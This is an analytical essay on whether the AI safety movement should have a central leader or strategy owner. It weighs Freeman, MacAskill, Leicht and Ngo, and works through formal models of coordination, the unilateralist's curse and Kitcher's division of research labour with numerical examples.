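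Her explanation was that no group stays without structure for long. If members refuse to create a formal structure, an informal one forms among friends who already talk to each other and consult each other before decisions. Freeman called such friends an elite when they had power over a larger group without being directly responsible to it. They needn't be plotting anything, or even want the power. But other members don't know the rules for making decisions, and they can't remove people they never appointed. In the groups Freeman described, being college-educated, having the right friends and having plenty of free time helped people join the circle much more than competence did.

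She called a second problem the star system. Journalists want to know what a movement thinks, and if it has no spokespeople they pick women who have attracted public attention. Other members resent these women for speaking for a movement that never chose them, and some attack them. The "star" then leaves or stops feeling responsible to the movement, which makes her even less accountable.

The essay says AI safety has both problems. It identifies the Constellation circle and the large funder as the informal elites. It also says that outsiders hold Anthropic's employees responsible for campaigners who want much stricter regulation, and associate Coefficient Giving's leaders with effective altruism. The essay supposes that both groups resent this, but offers no evidence.

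Freeman acknowledged that unstructured groups sometimes succeed. The successful ones had a narrow task, a small and similar membership, constant communication, and enough overlap in skills that nobody was indispensable. A six-person research team can meet all these conditions. A field of more than a thousand people that includes both lobbyists and mathematicians can't meet any of them without dividing into smaller groups.

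Her remedies, however, would spread authority among as many people as was reasonable, rather than give it to a single leader. She wanted groups to delegate authority over specific tasks democratically, and to keep the people they chose answerable to the members. Jobs should go to people with the ability and interest to do them, and should rotate slowly enough for people to learn them. Members should share information and have equal access to resources. The 2026 essay is compatible with this, since it calls for "a group of people" to provide direction but doesn't specify how many, what powers they would have or who would choose them.

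Cathy Levine, an anarchist and feminist, replied to Freeman in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), published in the magazine Black Rose. She argued that small groups were a deliberate strategy, because large organisations turn members into cogs and reward aggressive speakers. In her view, members of a small group who trust each other can notice who dominates and do something about it. She also thought Freeman's side had confused the movement's lack of direction with its reliance on small groups, and that a formal structure would not supply a strategy.

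Levine seems right about that. Electing a council for AI safety would not settle whether its members should support a pause. But she offers little on decisions that affect people outside the small group, such as whether the movement should endorse a bill, and those are the decisions people want a leader to make. Both writers relied on their own experience of the movement they were writing about and counted nothing, so their accounts of how groups go wrong are plausible but don't show how often it happens.

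AI safety also differs from Freeman's groups in where informal power comes from. The elites she described depended mostly on friendship, although she mentioned members who controlled a needed resource, such as a husband's printing press. In AI safety, much of this power depends on who owns the money. If members elected a president, Coefficient Giving would still decide where its money goes. The president might give journalists somebody to call, which would help with the star problem, but the more powerful informal leaders would keep their power.

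The essay also argues that somebody will end up leading the movement anyway, and that without good formal leaders it may get another Sam Bankman-Fried. One commenter replied with the Bible passage in which the Israelites ask for a king and the prophet Samuel warns them what a king will take from them. An official post could attract people like Bankman-Fried, and would give them better access to donors and the press than an ambitious outsider would have. A fixed term and a procedure for removal would limit the damage, but the movement would still be embarrassed if its leader turned out to be a fraud. These safeguards matter more to the argument than formality does, because a formal leader whom nobody can remove is no more accountable than an informal one.

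### Why have a single strategy owner?

None of these proposals would make one person or body responsible for all of AI safety's strategy. MacAskill came fairly close to suggesting this for effective altruism in 2023. He said he would be interested to see a new head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, or somebody at Open Philanthropy, experiment with centralising some areas, provided that they really wanted the job and could build the legitimacy for it. But this was a concession in a piece that leaned against centralisation. The strongest case for giving one person or body that responsibility is therefore partly a reconstruction.

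*The missing piece* warns that time for effective action is running out, but uses this to argue for a common framework rather than a single owner. A supporter of a single owner would add that discussion takes time. If congressional staff want an answer on a draft bill by Friday, 12 organisations may not agree on one in time. An owner could answer the same day, and could also make a deal that requires concessions. Legislators would only value that deal if the owner could stop the other groups from attacking it later.

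The argument about trade-offs draws more on MacAskill. He observed that charities have no prices to show which services people need most, so the usual case for leaving things to a market is weaker for them. He also listed matters where one group's actions affect all the others, such as handling people who behave badly, publishing dangerous information or accepting a very public donor. A campaign that causes researchers to lose access to a company's models is a similar case, since neither the campaigners nor the researchers have much reason to weigh its gains against its losses, whereas an owner would.

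MacAskill observed that often nobody was responsible when something went wrong, but he did not conclude that one person should take responsibility for everything. Someone who wants one person in charge would go further and argue that a named person whose job is to notice gaps, and who can be blamed for missing them, will notice more than a thousand people who each assume it is somebody else's job.

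The usual objection is that the owner wouldn't know enough. A message that works on a national security official in Washington may put off a student in Berlin, and the people who deal with each of them are better judges of what to say. MacAskill also thought competition improved services, because providers had to worry about losing users. An owner who closed the second of two similar training courses might never learn that it was the better one. One reader of his analysis thought the movement's position between a company and a free-for-all might be a strength, because people shared research and advice as though they belonged to one organisation but needed no permission to start something new.

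A strategy owner can also create gaps. If people believe that the centre is handling a problem, they don't work on it, so a job that the centre neglects doesn't get done. MacAskill's remedy was for the central organisations to state clearly and repeatedly what they did and did not take responsibility for. A strategy owner could also publish a list of jobs that nobody has taken on. That would keep much of the benefit of having somebody look for gaps, without requiring the power to close a training course.

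### Stopping bad projects and stopping good ones

A central body could also stop low-quality or dishonest projects before they damaged everyone else. MacAskill considered the handling of bad actors one of the two biggest arguments for centralisation. The existing safeguard is largely cultural. People planning something large ask others for comments first and are supposed to hold back if most think it harmful, but someone with bad intentions can choose not to ask.

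But a central body that can stop bad projects can also stop good ones. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, describes how people advised ControlAI to stick to "current issues" rather than talk to politicians about extinction. ControlAI went ahead anyway. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation. If those advisers had run a central body with a veto, the campaign might never have happened.

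This is ControlAI's own account of its success, and lawmakers can support a campaign without passing a law. The advisers may also have feared harms that take longer than a year to appear. Still, the case is useful because sensible people confidently predicted what politicians would tolerate, and at least the immediate reaction was much better than they expected.

MacAskill's deeper worry was that a movement could become stuck with its founders' views. If the founders are influential and wrong, people who disagree tend to leave, and those who remain find the original views more and more obvious. A central body might speed this up by hiring and funding people who accept its plan. He cited the physicist Max Planck's joke that science advances one funeral at a time. AI safety may have less time than physics did to replace mistaken views, and some of its founding ideas are probably wrong because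 they predate large language models.

An owner could respond to this objection too, by setting aside money for people who think the plan is mistaken, much as the 2025 proposal would keep rival approaches in the written plan. But the owner would choose which dissenters to fund, and people are less likely to fund dissenters whose views they find foolish than those whose views they find interesting.

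MacAskill said that centralisation leads to fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the bad projects can be. The worst outcome of a training course is usually a wasted grant, so a veto seems unnecessary. But a single mistake in releasing information that could help somebody make a weapon could outweigh many good projects, so the case for some central check is much stronger there.

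### Nobody has to obey

MacAskill leaned towards decentralisation mainly because he doubted that much more centralisation was possible. A central body could do little to people who rejected its plan, and even withholding invitations or grants would seem harsh if they had only disagreed about strategy. A formal membership system, like those of the Sierra Club or the NAACP, would make the boundary clearer, but he thought it would be extremely hard to introduce. He also saw no obvious candidate for leader. That person would need the ability, desire and legitimacy to lead, and have nothing more important to do.

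This objection has a large exception in AI safety. Coefficient Giving supplies over half of the known funding, so a strategy owner with its backing could enforce much of a plan. But the plan's authority would then come from the funder, and the strategy owner would have little independence from it. An owner chosen by the members and opposed by the funder would find the plan much harder to enforce.

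Even with Coefficient's help, the strategy owner would have limited power. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI answer to their employers. Campaign groups funded by small donations or other donors could ignore the owner, and these are often the groups that cautious insiders would most like to restrain. The owner would therefore have the most control over organisations that already resemble the funder and the least over those most likely to cause a serious conflict.

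Some central bodies get people to follow them without threats. The American Psychiatric Association publishes a manual that defines mental disorders, and psychiatrists widely accept its definitions. MacAskill thought effective altruism could use some such agreed definitions, and that AI safety needed them even more. He also listed services in philosophy that became influential because people found them useful, including a ranking of graduate programmes that Brian Leiter originally created by himself. For effective altruism he proposed a guide to the movement's projects, a quarterly journal, and an organisation to watch for major risks to the movement.

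None of these would settle a real conflict. A guide to the movement can list two groups that are lobbying for opposite bills, but it can't make either of them stop. The enforcement problem mainly rules out a strategy owner who negotiates for the movement and promises a legislator that it will accept a compromise. An owner who only advises, by publishing a list of gaps and trying to persuade people to fill them, just needs people to pay attention.

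### Would it be easier to decentralise later?

MacAskill conceded that it seems harder for a decentralised movement to centralise than for a centralised one to decentralise. If so, centralising now keeps both options open. He ranked this and the handling of bad actors as the most important arguments for centralising.

Legal structures partly support his claim. Effective Ventures could let the projects it housed leave, and in 2023 he expected about half of them to do so within a year or two. EA Funds, a grantmaking project, had already separated from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Combining independent organisations would require every board to agree to give up its independence. But Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, started separately, merged with the Centre and then separated again. By MacAskill's own account, effective altruism also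 became more centralised after about 2015, though it was smaller then, which presumably made that easier.

Funding, by contrast, is easier to centralise than to decentralise. MacAskill wanted more large donors but admitted that this was hard to achieve. Wealth is so unevenly distributed that one or two donors will tend to supply most of a small movement's funds, whatever anyone plans. AI safety is already centralised in this respect, and a decision to decentralise would not create more large donors.

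The effects of centralisation on beliefs and reputations may be even harder to reverse. If a central body spends five years supporting one approach, researchers who preferred another will have left or retrained, and dissolving the body won't bring them back. A leader's scandal would also keep damaging the movement's reputation after the leader resigned. People in the central body would have salaries and status to protect. Freeman observed that when one person keeps a responsibility too long, others come to see it as that person's property, and it becomes hard to take back.

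MacAskill's two main points are also in tension. If a movement can barely centralise, it cannot easily centralise now to keep its options open. The argument for centralising now works best for a role that ends automatically, such as a two-year post with a fixed budget, because nobody has to fight to abolish it. It gives little support to merging funders or committing the field to one research programme.

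### One voice or many

Outsiders often treat a movement as a single body however it organises itself. MacAskill thought that effective altruism therefore had the drawbacks of looking centralised without the benefits of coordination. One response is to gain those benefits by appointing somebody to speak for everyone. Leicht would instead make the groups look as different from each other as possible.

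Leicht (2025) argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that AI safety organisations resemble each other so closely that each bears the political risk of what the others do. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Some groups risked a lot to support it, and Leicht thinks its failure hurt most of the others too. He contrasts this with the climate movement, where extreme protests by groups such as Extinction Rebellion caused political trouble for some organisations but not for those with a clearly different focus.

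If the groups were visibly separate, each could take risks that are unwise for the whole movement. One could work entirely with Republicans and another with labour unions. A group that spent years warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks would have credibility if the attacks came, and would embarrass only itself if they didn't. Leicht also wants to separate kinds of work that many organisations combine. Scientists who report what experts agree on need to appear neutral, while campaigners sometimes need to provoke people. When one organisation does both, opponents can dismiss its scientists as campaigners. Opponents can also question an organisation's national loyalty, as Senator Ted Cruz did when he portrayed the policy staff of GovAI, a research centre based in Britain, as foreign agents.

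Leicht insists that the differences between groups have to be real. Groups should sometimes oppose each other's bills in public, even when this does some harm, because only that will convince outsiders that they are separate. One reader thought small organisations could pretend to be conservative while staying in touch with friends on the other side. That seems reckless for a movement that already attracts suspicion about who funds whom, and if the pretence were discovered, it would hurt every group that really was independent.

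Leicht perhaps underrates the risk that legislators who hear two safety groups contradict each other will decide to do nothing. His evidence is a handful of cases that he interprets himself, and it would be hard to show that a different arrangement would have protected anyone after SB 1047. But his argument counts heavily against having an official spokesperson. Without one, a research institute can truthfully tell a senator that it has nothing to do with a particular protest. That becomes less convincing once the institute and the protesters have recognised the same leader.

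PauseAI already has trouble with a shared name, and da Rui and Fournes begin *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* by explaining that PauseAI US is a separate organisation with different leaders and a different approach. They think a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand", and theirs is a pause on advanced general-purpose AI. They don't want everyone in AI safety to join the campaign. They borrow four roles from the activist Bill Moyer: citizens who understand the problem, organisers who bring them together, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who provoke from outside. PauseAI sees itself as the organiser and leaves most policy writing to others. It also refuses to ally with people it expects to encourage violence. In this scheme, each campaign has a single message, and people in different roles can support each other without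 a common leader.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht doubts that even one campaign can keep to a useful message, because the technology changes quickly. Leicht's example is a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which would now have an unworkable demand. Supporters often feel betrayed when leaders change the goal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. It is harder to predict whether thousands of volunteers who had marched for a pause would follow. A strategy owner for the whole field would face the same problem, with more followers and more demands to revise.

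Central direction can also make real support look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks populist opposition to the ban was effective because senators believed it was genuine. He argues that they might have discounted the calls they received if they could have traced them to an AI safety campaign.

A spokesperson would not fully control the message. When protesters rallied against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, Transformer found low-quality AI-generated coverage showing a screaming woman in front of a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS".

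### How a leader would look from outside

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) gives a broader reason to expect trouble. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time but was writing for himself, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and favours people who share its concerns when giving out jobs and grants. All advocacy groups do some of this, but Ngo thought the AI safety community did more than most because its members feel unusually responsible for the outcome, focus on elites, and often believe that a central plan is necessary.

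Outsiders can't easily check motives, so they judge by who gains power, and they resist. Ngo's examples of resistance include articles that treat AI safety as a conspiracy, criticism of billionaire funding, and the rise of a movement for unrestricted open-source AI. He expected the struggle to intensify as more people realised that control over AI matters, and to attract people much better at winning power struggles than AI safety researchers.

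Ngo's warning applies quite directly to the 2025 proposal. Ngo argues that anyone who tries to "ensure" that things go well, or to write a "sufficient" plan, will want to control other people, who might otherwise ruin it. Trying to control them provokes resistance, which makes the planner more worried and more eager for control. The final step of the 2025 draft, worldwide enforcement, requires control over every government and company that could build dangerous AI. Ngo would rather people make contributions that improve the odds if the rest of the world cooperates.

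A later reviewer on the same page thought Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to avoid political conflict. In the reviewer's view, American politics polarises any issue that becomes prominent enough, so AI safety would attract enemies however modestly its members behaved. That is a fair point about new laws, which somebody will always oppose. It matters less for how the movement organises itself, because its members can still avoid giving opponents easy grounds for criticism.

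It isn't clear that having no leader looks less suspicious, though, because a hidden network of funders and friends does exist, and journalists who look for it will find it. Ngo recommended paying more attention to legitimacy, and an open mandate with published limits might look better than private, informal influence. But a mandate from a few hundred AI safety workers would carry no weight with the public, most of whom have never heard of them. This would be a manageable problem for a leader who claimed only to run the movement's shared services and keep a list of neglected work, but a leader who claimed to be responsible for getting humanity safely through the arrival of superintelligence would soon have to explain who had given them that responsibility.

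## What formal models say about central and separate decisions

MacAskill thought that a more centralised movement would start fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. A formal model can quantify such a claim once we specify how many people are deciding, what each of them knows, and whether they want the same thing. Four models from software engineering, economics and philosophy bear on whether a movement needs a strategy owner. Their results differ because they describe different kinds of work, all of which AI safety includes.

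### Keeping everyone informed

The simplest argument for a centre is that it reduces the number of links groups need to coordinate. If each of n groups has to coordinate with every other, they need n(n−1)/2 links, so five groups need 10 and 20 groups need 190. If the groups talk only to a separate hub, 20 groups need 20 links. The reduction grows quickly with size (40 groups need 40 links instead of 780), but three groups need three links either way.

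Frederick Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, used this formula to explain why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. He also counted the time spent on training, since somebody has to teach each newcomer the technology, the goals and the plan of work. In his example, three people have four months to finish a task, but the first month's work takes them two. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. The training uses three person-months that nobody had planned for, and the project finishes as late as if nobody had joined. AI safety nearly tripled its staff between 2022 and 2025, so the field has presumably spent a lot of time training newcomers. A shared plan that they could read would reduce that time.

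The figure of 190 is a maximum that applies only if every group's work depends on every other's. Brooks contrasted programming with reaping wheat, where workers can divide a field and never speak. A team that studies the insides of neural networks and a team that drafts state laws are more like the reapers. Groups can also reduce the number of links by forming clusters. If 20 groups form four clusters of five, each cluster has 10 internal links and the four clusters' representatives have six more between them, for a total of 46 links without a hub.

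The hub saves a lot of labour but no time. Suppose each link takes a one-hour call every month. Each group spends 19 hours a month on calls without a hub and one hour with it. But without a hub, the 20 groups can talk ten pairs at a time and finish all 190 calls in 19 hours. A hub with one person on the phone needs 20 hours just to listen, before it reports anything back. That delay matters little for a conference calendar, but much more when a senator's office wants an answer the same day.

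Passing news through a hub also loses detail. If a listener takes in 80% of what matters in each call, a group gets 80% of another group's news directly and 64% through the hub. A summariser is likely to drop whatever looks minor, such as one aide's objection to one word in a bill. But somebody who hears all 20 accounts may notice that three groups are writing the same course, which any two groups talking to each other could miss.

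None of this requires the hub to make decisions. An umbrella body with a good directory and a newsletter could provide most of the saving, so the arithmetic is a reasonable argument for having someone collect and pass on information, but only a weak argument for having a leader.

### When only the separate groups know the facts

A leader might still be necessary if the groups' decisions have to match. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, studied this problem in a firm with two divisions. Each division has one decision to make, and only its manager knows the local conditions. The division loses profit if its decision fits those conditions badly, and also if the two divisions' decisions are far apart. The first division's loss is

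(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

where θ₁ stands for its local conditions, d₁ and d₂ are the two decisions, and δ is the importance of coordination relative to local fit. The managers can talk to each other and then decide separately. Alternatively, they can report to a headquarters that cares equally about both divisions and makes both decisions. Nobody can verify what the managers say, and headquarters can't promise in advance how it will respond.

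Suppose two AI safety groups, in Brussels and Washington, are each drafting a rule on how long companies must test a model before release. The rules should be similar, so that companies can follow both. Washington's legislators would accept the usual testing period, while Brussels needs 10 days more. If coordination matters as much as local fit (δ = 1), a headquarters that knew all this would add six days in Brussels and four in Washington. But a Brussels manager who cares only about Brussels would do better by claiming to need 15 extra days, because headquarters would then add nine there and six in Washington. Headquarters expects exaggeration and discounts what it hears, so the managers can only convey that their needs fall within some range, and the ranges get wider as the needs get more unusual.

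The managers also exaggerate to each other. They reveal more to headquarters than to each other, because headquarters gives a manager's division more weight than the other manager does. But headquarters' advantage shrinks as coordination becomes more important. Headquarters then pushes harder for a compromise and pays less attention to local reports, so the managers exaggerate more. Managers who decide separately pay more attention to each other, since a mismatch would hurt them both, and have less reason to exaggerate.

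In Alonso and colleagues' model, headquarters does better than separate managers only when coordination is important and the managers are fairly biased towards their own divisions. Let λ be the weight a manager puts on their own division's profits, with 1 − λ on the other's, so a manager with λ = ½ cares about both equally and one with λ = 1 cares only about their own. They proved that if λ is above ½ but below 17/28 (about 0.61), separate managers do better however important coordination is. At 17/28, a manager values their own division's profits about one and a half times as much as the other's. Separate managers also do better with any amount of bias if coordination matters little enough.

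The differences are small, though. The following figures assume δ = 1 and use a scale on which 1 is the average loss if both divisions ignored local conditions. Even a perfectly informed headquarters would lose 0.40, because the two divisions need different things. If the managers care only about their own divisions, the loss is 0.50 when they decide separately and 0.46 when headquarters decides. If λ is 0.6, the losses are 0.420 and 0.421. Starting from selfish managers who decide separately, making them care about each other's divisions to this degree reduces the loss by 0.08, twice as much as letting headquarters decide.

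Two companies seem to have learned this from experience. Before 1918, managers at General Motors received a share of their own division's profits, however the rest of the company did. The company later set up committees where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas, and added a bonus that depended partly on the whole company's profit. Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, thought the bonus was almost as important as the committees. BP's exploration division, which had nearly 50 semi-autonomous units, created similar peer groups and stopped promoting managers who did well alone but rarely helped other units. Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical test of their predictions, so these cases are only illustrations, but they suggest that a large funder could try asking grant applicants whom they have helped.

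Two research teams that would both be pleased if either solved a problem are close to λ = ½, and in this model they should talk directly and decide for themselves. A group that wants to pause AI and a group whose staff advise Anthropic are much further apart. They may not fit the model, because even its most selfish manager is indifferent to the other division, while some people in AI safety would regard the other side's success as a loss. Central direction looks most useful for groups like these, but the headquarters in the model gives weight to both sides and can impose its decision. A strategy owner from either camp would struggle to give weight to both, and nobody currently has the power to impose a decision on them.

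The basic model also assumes that the two divisions are equals and decide at the same time. If one decides first, it can choose what suits it, knowing that the other will have to adjust, so the decisions end up further apart. In this version, headquarters does better for any degree of bias once coordination is important enough, although separate managers still do better if their aims are close enough. Differences in size can also favour headquarters. These unequal versions describe lobbying better than the basic model does, since a large group can announce its bill and leave the small ones to support it or split the movement.

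People in laboratory experiments behaved somewhat worse than the theory predicts. In *Communication and behavior in organizations* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2019), subjects played the managers of a similar organisation. They shared information almost as well as they could have, but used it poorly. Separate managers were worse than predicted at adapting to local needs, and central managers were worse than predicted at coordinating, though these should have been their respective strengths. In Cooper and Brandts's *Truth Be Told* (2018), two divisions either chose their own product types or had a central manager impose them. Central control made it easier to match the products but harder to use what only the divisions knew, which is the trade-off the theory describes.

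### One bad judgement among many

The unilateralist's curse is a different problem, and it makes secrets hard to keep. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models it with people who all want the common good and disagree only about the facts. Nobody knows a project's true value, which may be positive or negative. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

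Suppose the true value is −1, and the judges' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A judge wrongly goes ahead if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of five judges does so is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. With 20 judges, it is 97%. If the five take a majority vote, at least three have to make the mistake, and the chance falls to 3%.

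The ranking reverses for good projects. If the true value is +1, a single owner wrongly refuses 16% of the time, while five groups acting freely all refuse in only about 1 in 10,000 cases. The last two rows of the table extend the model to groups that need a grant, treating each funder as one more independent judge with the same typical error.

| Who decides | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) does not go ahead |
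|---|---|---|
| One owner | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five groups | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |
| Any one of five groups, with one funder's approval | 9% | 16% |
| Any one of five groups, with approval from either of two funders | 17% | 2.5% |

The first two rows show MacAskill's trade-off in numbers. Which mistake matters more depends on how many of the projects people propose are good and how many are harmful. If the two mistakes are equally bad, free action does better than one owner once good projects are about 2.6 times as common as harmful ones, and better than a majority vote once they are about 18 times as common. The model ignores the time a vote takes, but the comparison still weakens the argument that the curse calls for a single leader, because the five groups' combined judgement protects against both mistakes better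 than one person's does.

The fourth row shows the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. Their main example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. If advocates required every AI safety group to approve a public statement before anyone published it, each group would have the same kind of veto.

The rows with funders suggest that the curse is weaker in AI safety than the number of organisations would imply. A training programme or a new institute needs money, and where Coefficient Giving is the only realistic source, its refusal stops most bad projects and some good ones. Adding a second independent funder saves most of those good projects but also lets more bad ones through. Publishing a dangerous technique, however, costs almost nothing, so researchers can do it without a funder's approval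 and the 58% applies in full.

#### Remedies without a central authority

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, not a single decision-maker for all such cases. Under this principle, people who can act alone make themselves less likely to do so, just enough to cancel the bias. One way is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. This takes time, and people may not know who else is in the same position. If the question is whether to reveal something dangerous, discussing it widely may cause the harm everyone wanted to avoid.

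People can also correct for the curse without talking to each other. Before acting, each person asks what the project would probably be worth if theirs were the highest estimate in the group. If projects' true values vary around zero with the same spread as the errors in the estimates, each person should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. With the higher bar, a group of four goes ahead with a project worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with about 50% if they act on any positive estimate. However, all four also pass up a project worth +1 about 6% of the time. Each person also needs a fair idea of how many others could act, and few people can do this calculation for a real decision.

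The remaining remedies let people keep their opinions but defer in what they do, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, but nobody would accept it. A more practical rule is to follow existing laws and customs. For example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers with possible uses in biological weapons. Where no such custom exists, those able to act can hold a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, they can imagine one and act only if they expect the majority to agree.

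A large group of American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Coordinating the pause required a meeting and a good deal of professional pressure, but not a permanent leader.

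A group that decides by vote must first settle who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote limited to those who could act would be biased towards acting. This seems a serious problem for AI safety, because a vote among researchers with access to the most capable models would leave out everyone who refused on principle to work for the companies that build them. There is also an argument for excluding people who could act but intend to ignore the result, since they would give up none of their freedom while the other voters gave up some.

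#### Do mavericks do more good than harm?

Bostrom and colleagues raised the best objection to their own principle, which is that history doesn't clearly support it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access presumably thought leaking them would do harm. If he had followed an imaginary vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, emphasizes this concession and argues that people who act without permission have mostly benefited everyone else.

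The paper offers two answers. People may remember the successes better than the failures because the successes were rarer and more dramatic. And people in the past may have deferred to authority so much that the curse only brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. Neither side counted cases, and examples like Ellsberg can be met with counterexamples like Thomas Austin, the landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting.

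The second answer is more useful for AI safety because it turns the dispute into a question about present habits. The advisers who told ControlAI not to talk to politicians about extinction were applying the kind of pressure that already holds people back. A movement where people ask for comments before acting and depend on a few funders may not need more conformity in its campaigns, though its information security could be far too loose.

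#### When the errors are alike

The 58% and the 3% both assume that the groups' errors are independent. If all five groups always made the same error, any rule in the table's first four rows would give 16%. An intermediate case is more realistic for people who read the same forum posts and talk to the same friends. Partly shared errors weaken the curse, but they weaken majority approval, the best remedy for it, even more. If half of the variance in each group's error comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one group starts the harmful project falls from 58% to about 41%, but the chance that a majority approves it rises from 3% to about 11%. The chance that all five refuse a good project also rises, from almost zero to about 1.5%.

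Differences in skill also affect the results. An owner whose typical error is half as large as everyone else's approves the harmful project only 2% of the time, slightly less often than a majority of five ordinary judges. So a single owner can do better than a vote if the movement can find somebody with much better judgement. It isn't obvious what track record would identify this person, because the field has never seen the catastrophe it is trying to prevent. If instead one of the five free actors typically makes errors twice as large as the others', the harmful project goes ahead 65% of the time.

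These models assume that a project has one true value for everybody. But a protest outside Anthropic's office might help the campaign for a pause and harm researchers who need the company's cooperation. A vote can decide whether the protest takes place, but it won't be correcting a mistake by the losing side.

### Several research plans, or one

The curse arises when many people can act and one mistake is enough to cause harm. In research, letting many people act is often an advantage, because one success can be enough to solve the problem. Suppose plan A has a 40% chance of solving a problem if it gets all the money. With half the money it has a 30% chance, and an unrelated plan B has a 20% chance with the other half. The chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, so splitting the money gives a 44% chance that at least one works. Plan B is worth funding even though it is worse than plan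 A, because the second half of the money adds 14 percentage points if it goes to B and only 10 if it goes to A.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, analysed this problem for scientists. He imagined chemists who all want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and all agree that crystallography gives an individual the better chance of success. Every chemist therefore chooses it, and they have still not found the structure. A philosopher-monarch who could assign the chemists would have put some of them on the less promising method.

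How many people should work on each method depends on how quickly each method benefits from more workers. In one of Kitcher's versions, a method with n workers has a p(1 − e^(−kn)) chance of success, where p is its chance with unlimited effort and k measures how fast extra workers help. With 100 chemists, k = 0.05, and two methods with p of 60% and 30%, putting everyone on the better method gives about a 60% chance of success. The best division puts 57 people on the better method and 43 on the worse one, which raises the chance to about 83%.

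Kitcher showed that a prize can sometimes do nearly as well as a central planner. Suppose the chemists want only fame, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting the credit. Some will then leave the crowded method for the one with fewer rivals. In the same example, they split about 72 to 28 without a leader, and the chance of success is about 81%, far higher than if they ignored fame and each chose the most promising method.

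This works less well when a method needs a critical mass of researchers. One person who leaves a popular method for one nobody else uses achieves nothing, so nobody leaves. Kitcher's solution was a laboratory director who can take a whole team along. In AI safety, a funder can do the same by paying for an entire new institute. This supports having a few people with large budgets and different tastes, none of whom needs to be in charge of the others.

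Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two methods could not both succeed, whereas the 44% example allows for it. With the money split, plans A and B have 30% and 20% chances of success, so splitting beats the 40% chance from plan A alone only if the chance that both succeed is below 10 percentage points. If the plans are independent, that chance is 6%. If more than half of B's successes would come in cases where A also works, all the money should go to A. Two research groups with different names may well overlap this much if, say, both depend on language models reporting their reasoning honestly.

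*Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of Kitcher's model and several later ones, concludes that many of the benefits of dividing research work come from differences between researchers. Having many separate organisations isn't enough to produce these differences. If AI safety researchers follow the topics that Anthropic's staff find interesting, as the 2026 essay on informal leadership claims, they could all end up on the equivalent of crystallography without anyone ordering it. The prize mechanism would not help much, since a young researcher's career depends on what employers and funders like today, and the credit for solving alignment may come too late to matter.

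Kitcher also assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Once one chemist finds the molecule's structure, the others can check it and stop. Alignment researchers have no agreed test of whether a method will still work on a system far more capable than themselves. If plan B produces something that looks like a solution but isn't, companies may use it and stop waiting for plan A. Parallel research still seems sensible, but it needs people who are good at finding faults in the results, and extra plans are worth less without them.

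### Bills that need everyone

Suppose that each bill needs 100 units of political pressure to pass, counting lobbyists' time, calls from voters and money for advertising, and that the movement has 100 units in total. If 60 go to a liability bill and 40 to a licensing bill, neither passes. Either bill would pass with all 100, so even people who prefer one bill might be better off supporting the other than splitting the pressure.

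In practice nobody knows the exact threshold, but splitting the units is still worse. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 units, 100 units have a 50% chance of being enough, 60 have a 10% chance, and 40 have none. Kitcher's equations include this kind of case. When a method gains little from extra workers until it has a critical mass, and developing it fully would take the whole workforce, everybody should work on the method with the better prospects.

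The case for acting together is strongest for work where half an effort achieves almost nothing, such as passing a law or organizing a boycott or strike by AI researchers. Conferences, textbooks and most research are useful even in small amounts. It could therefore make sense for a movement to concentrate its lobbying but not its research.

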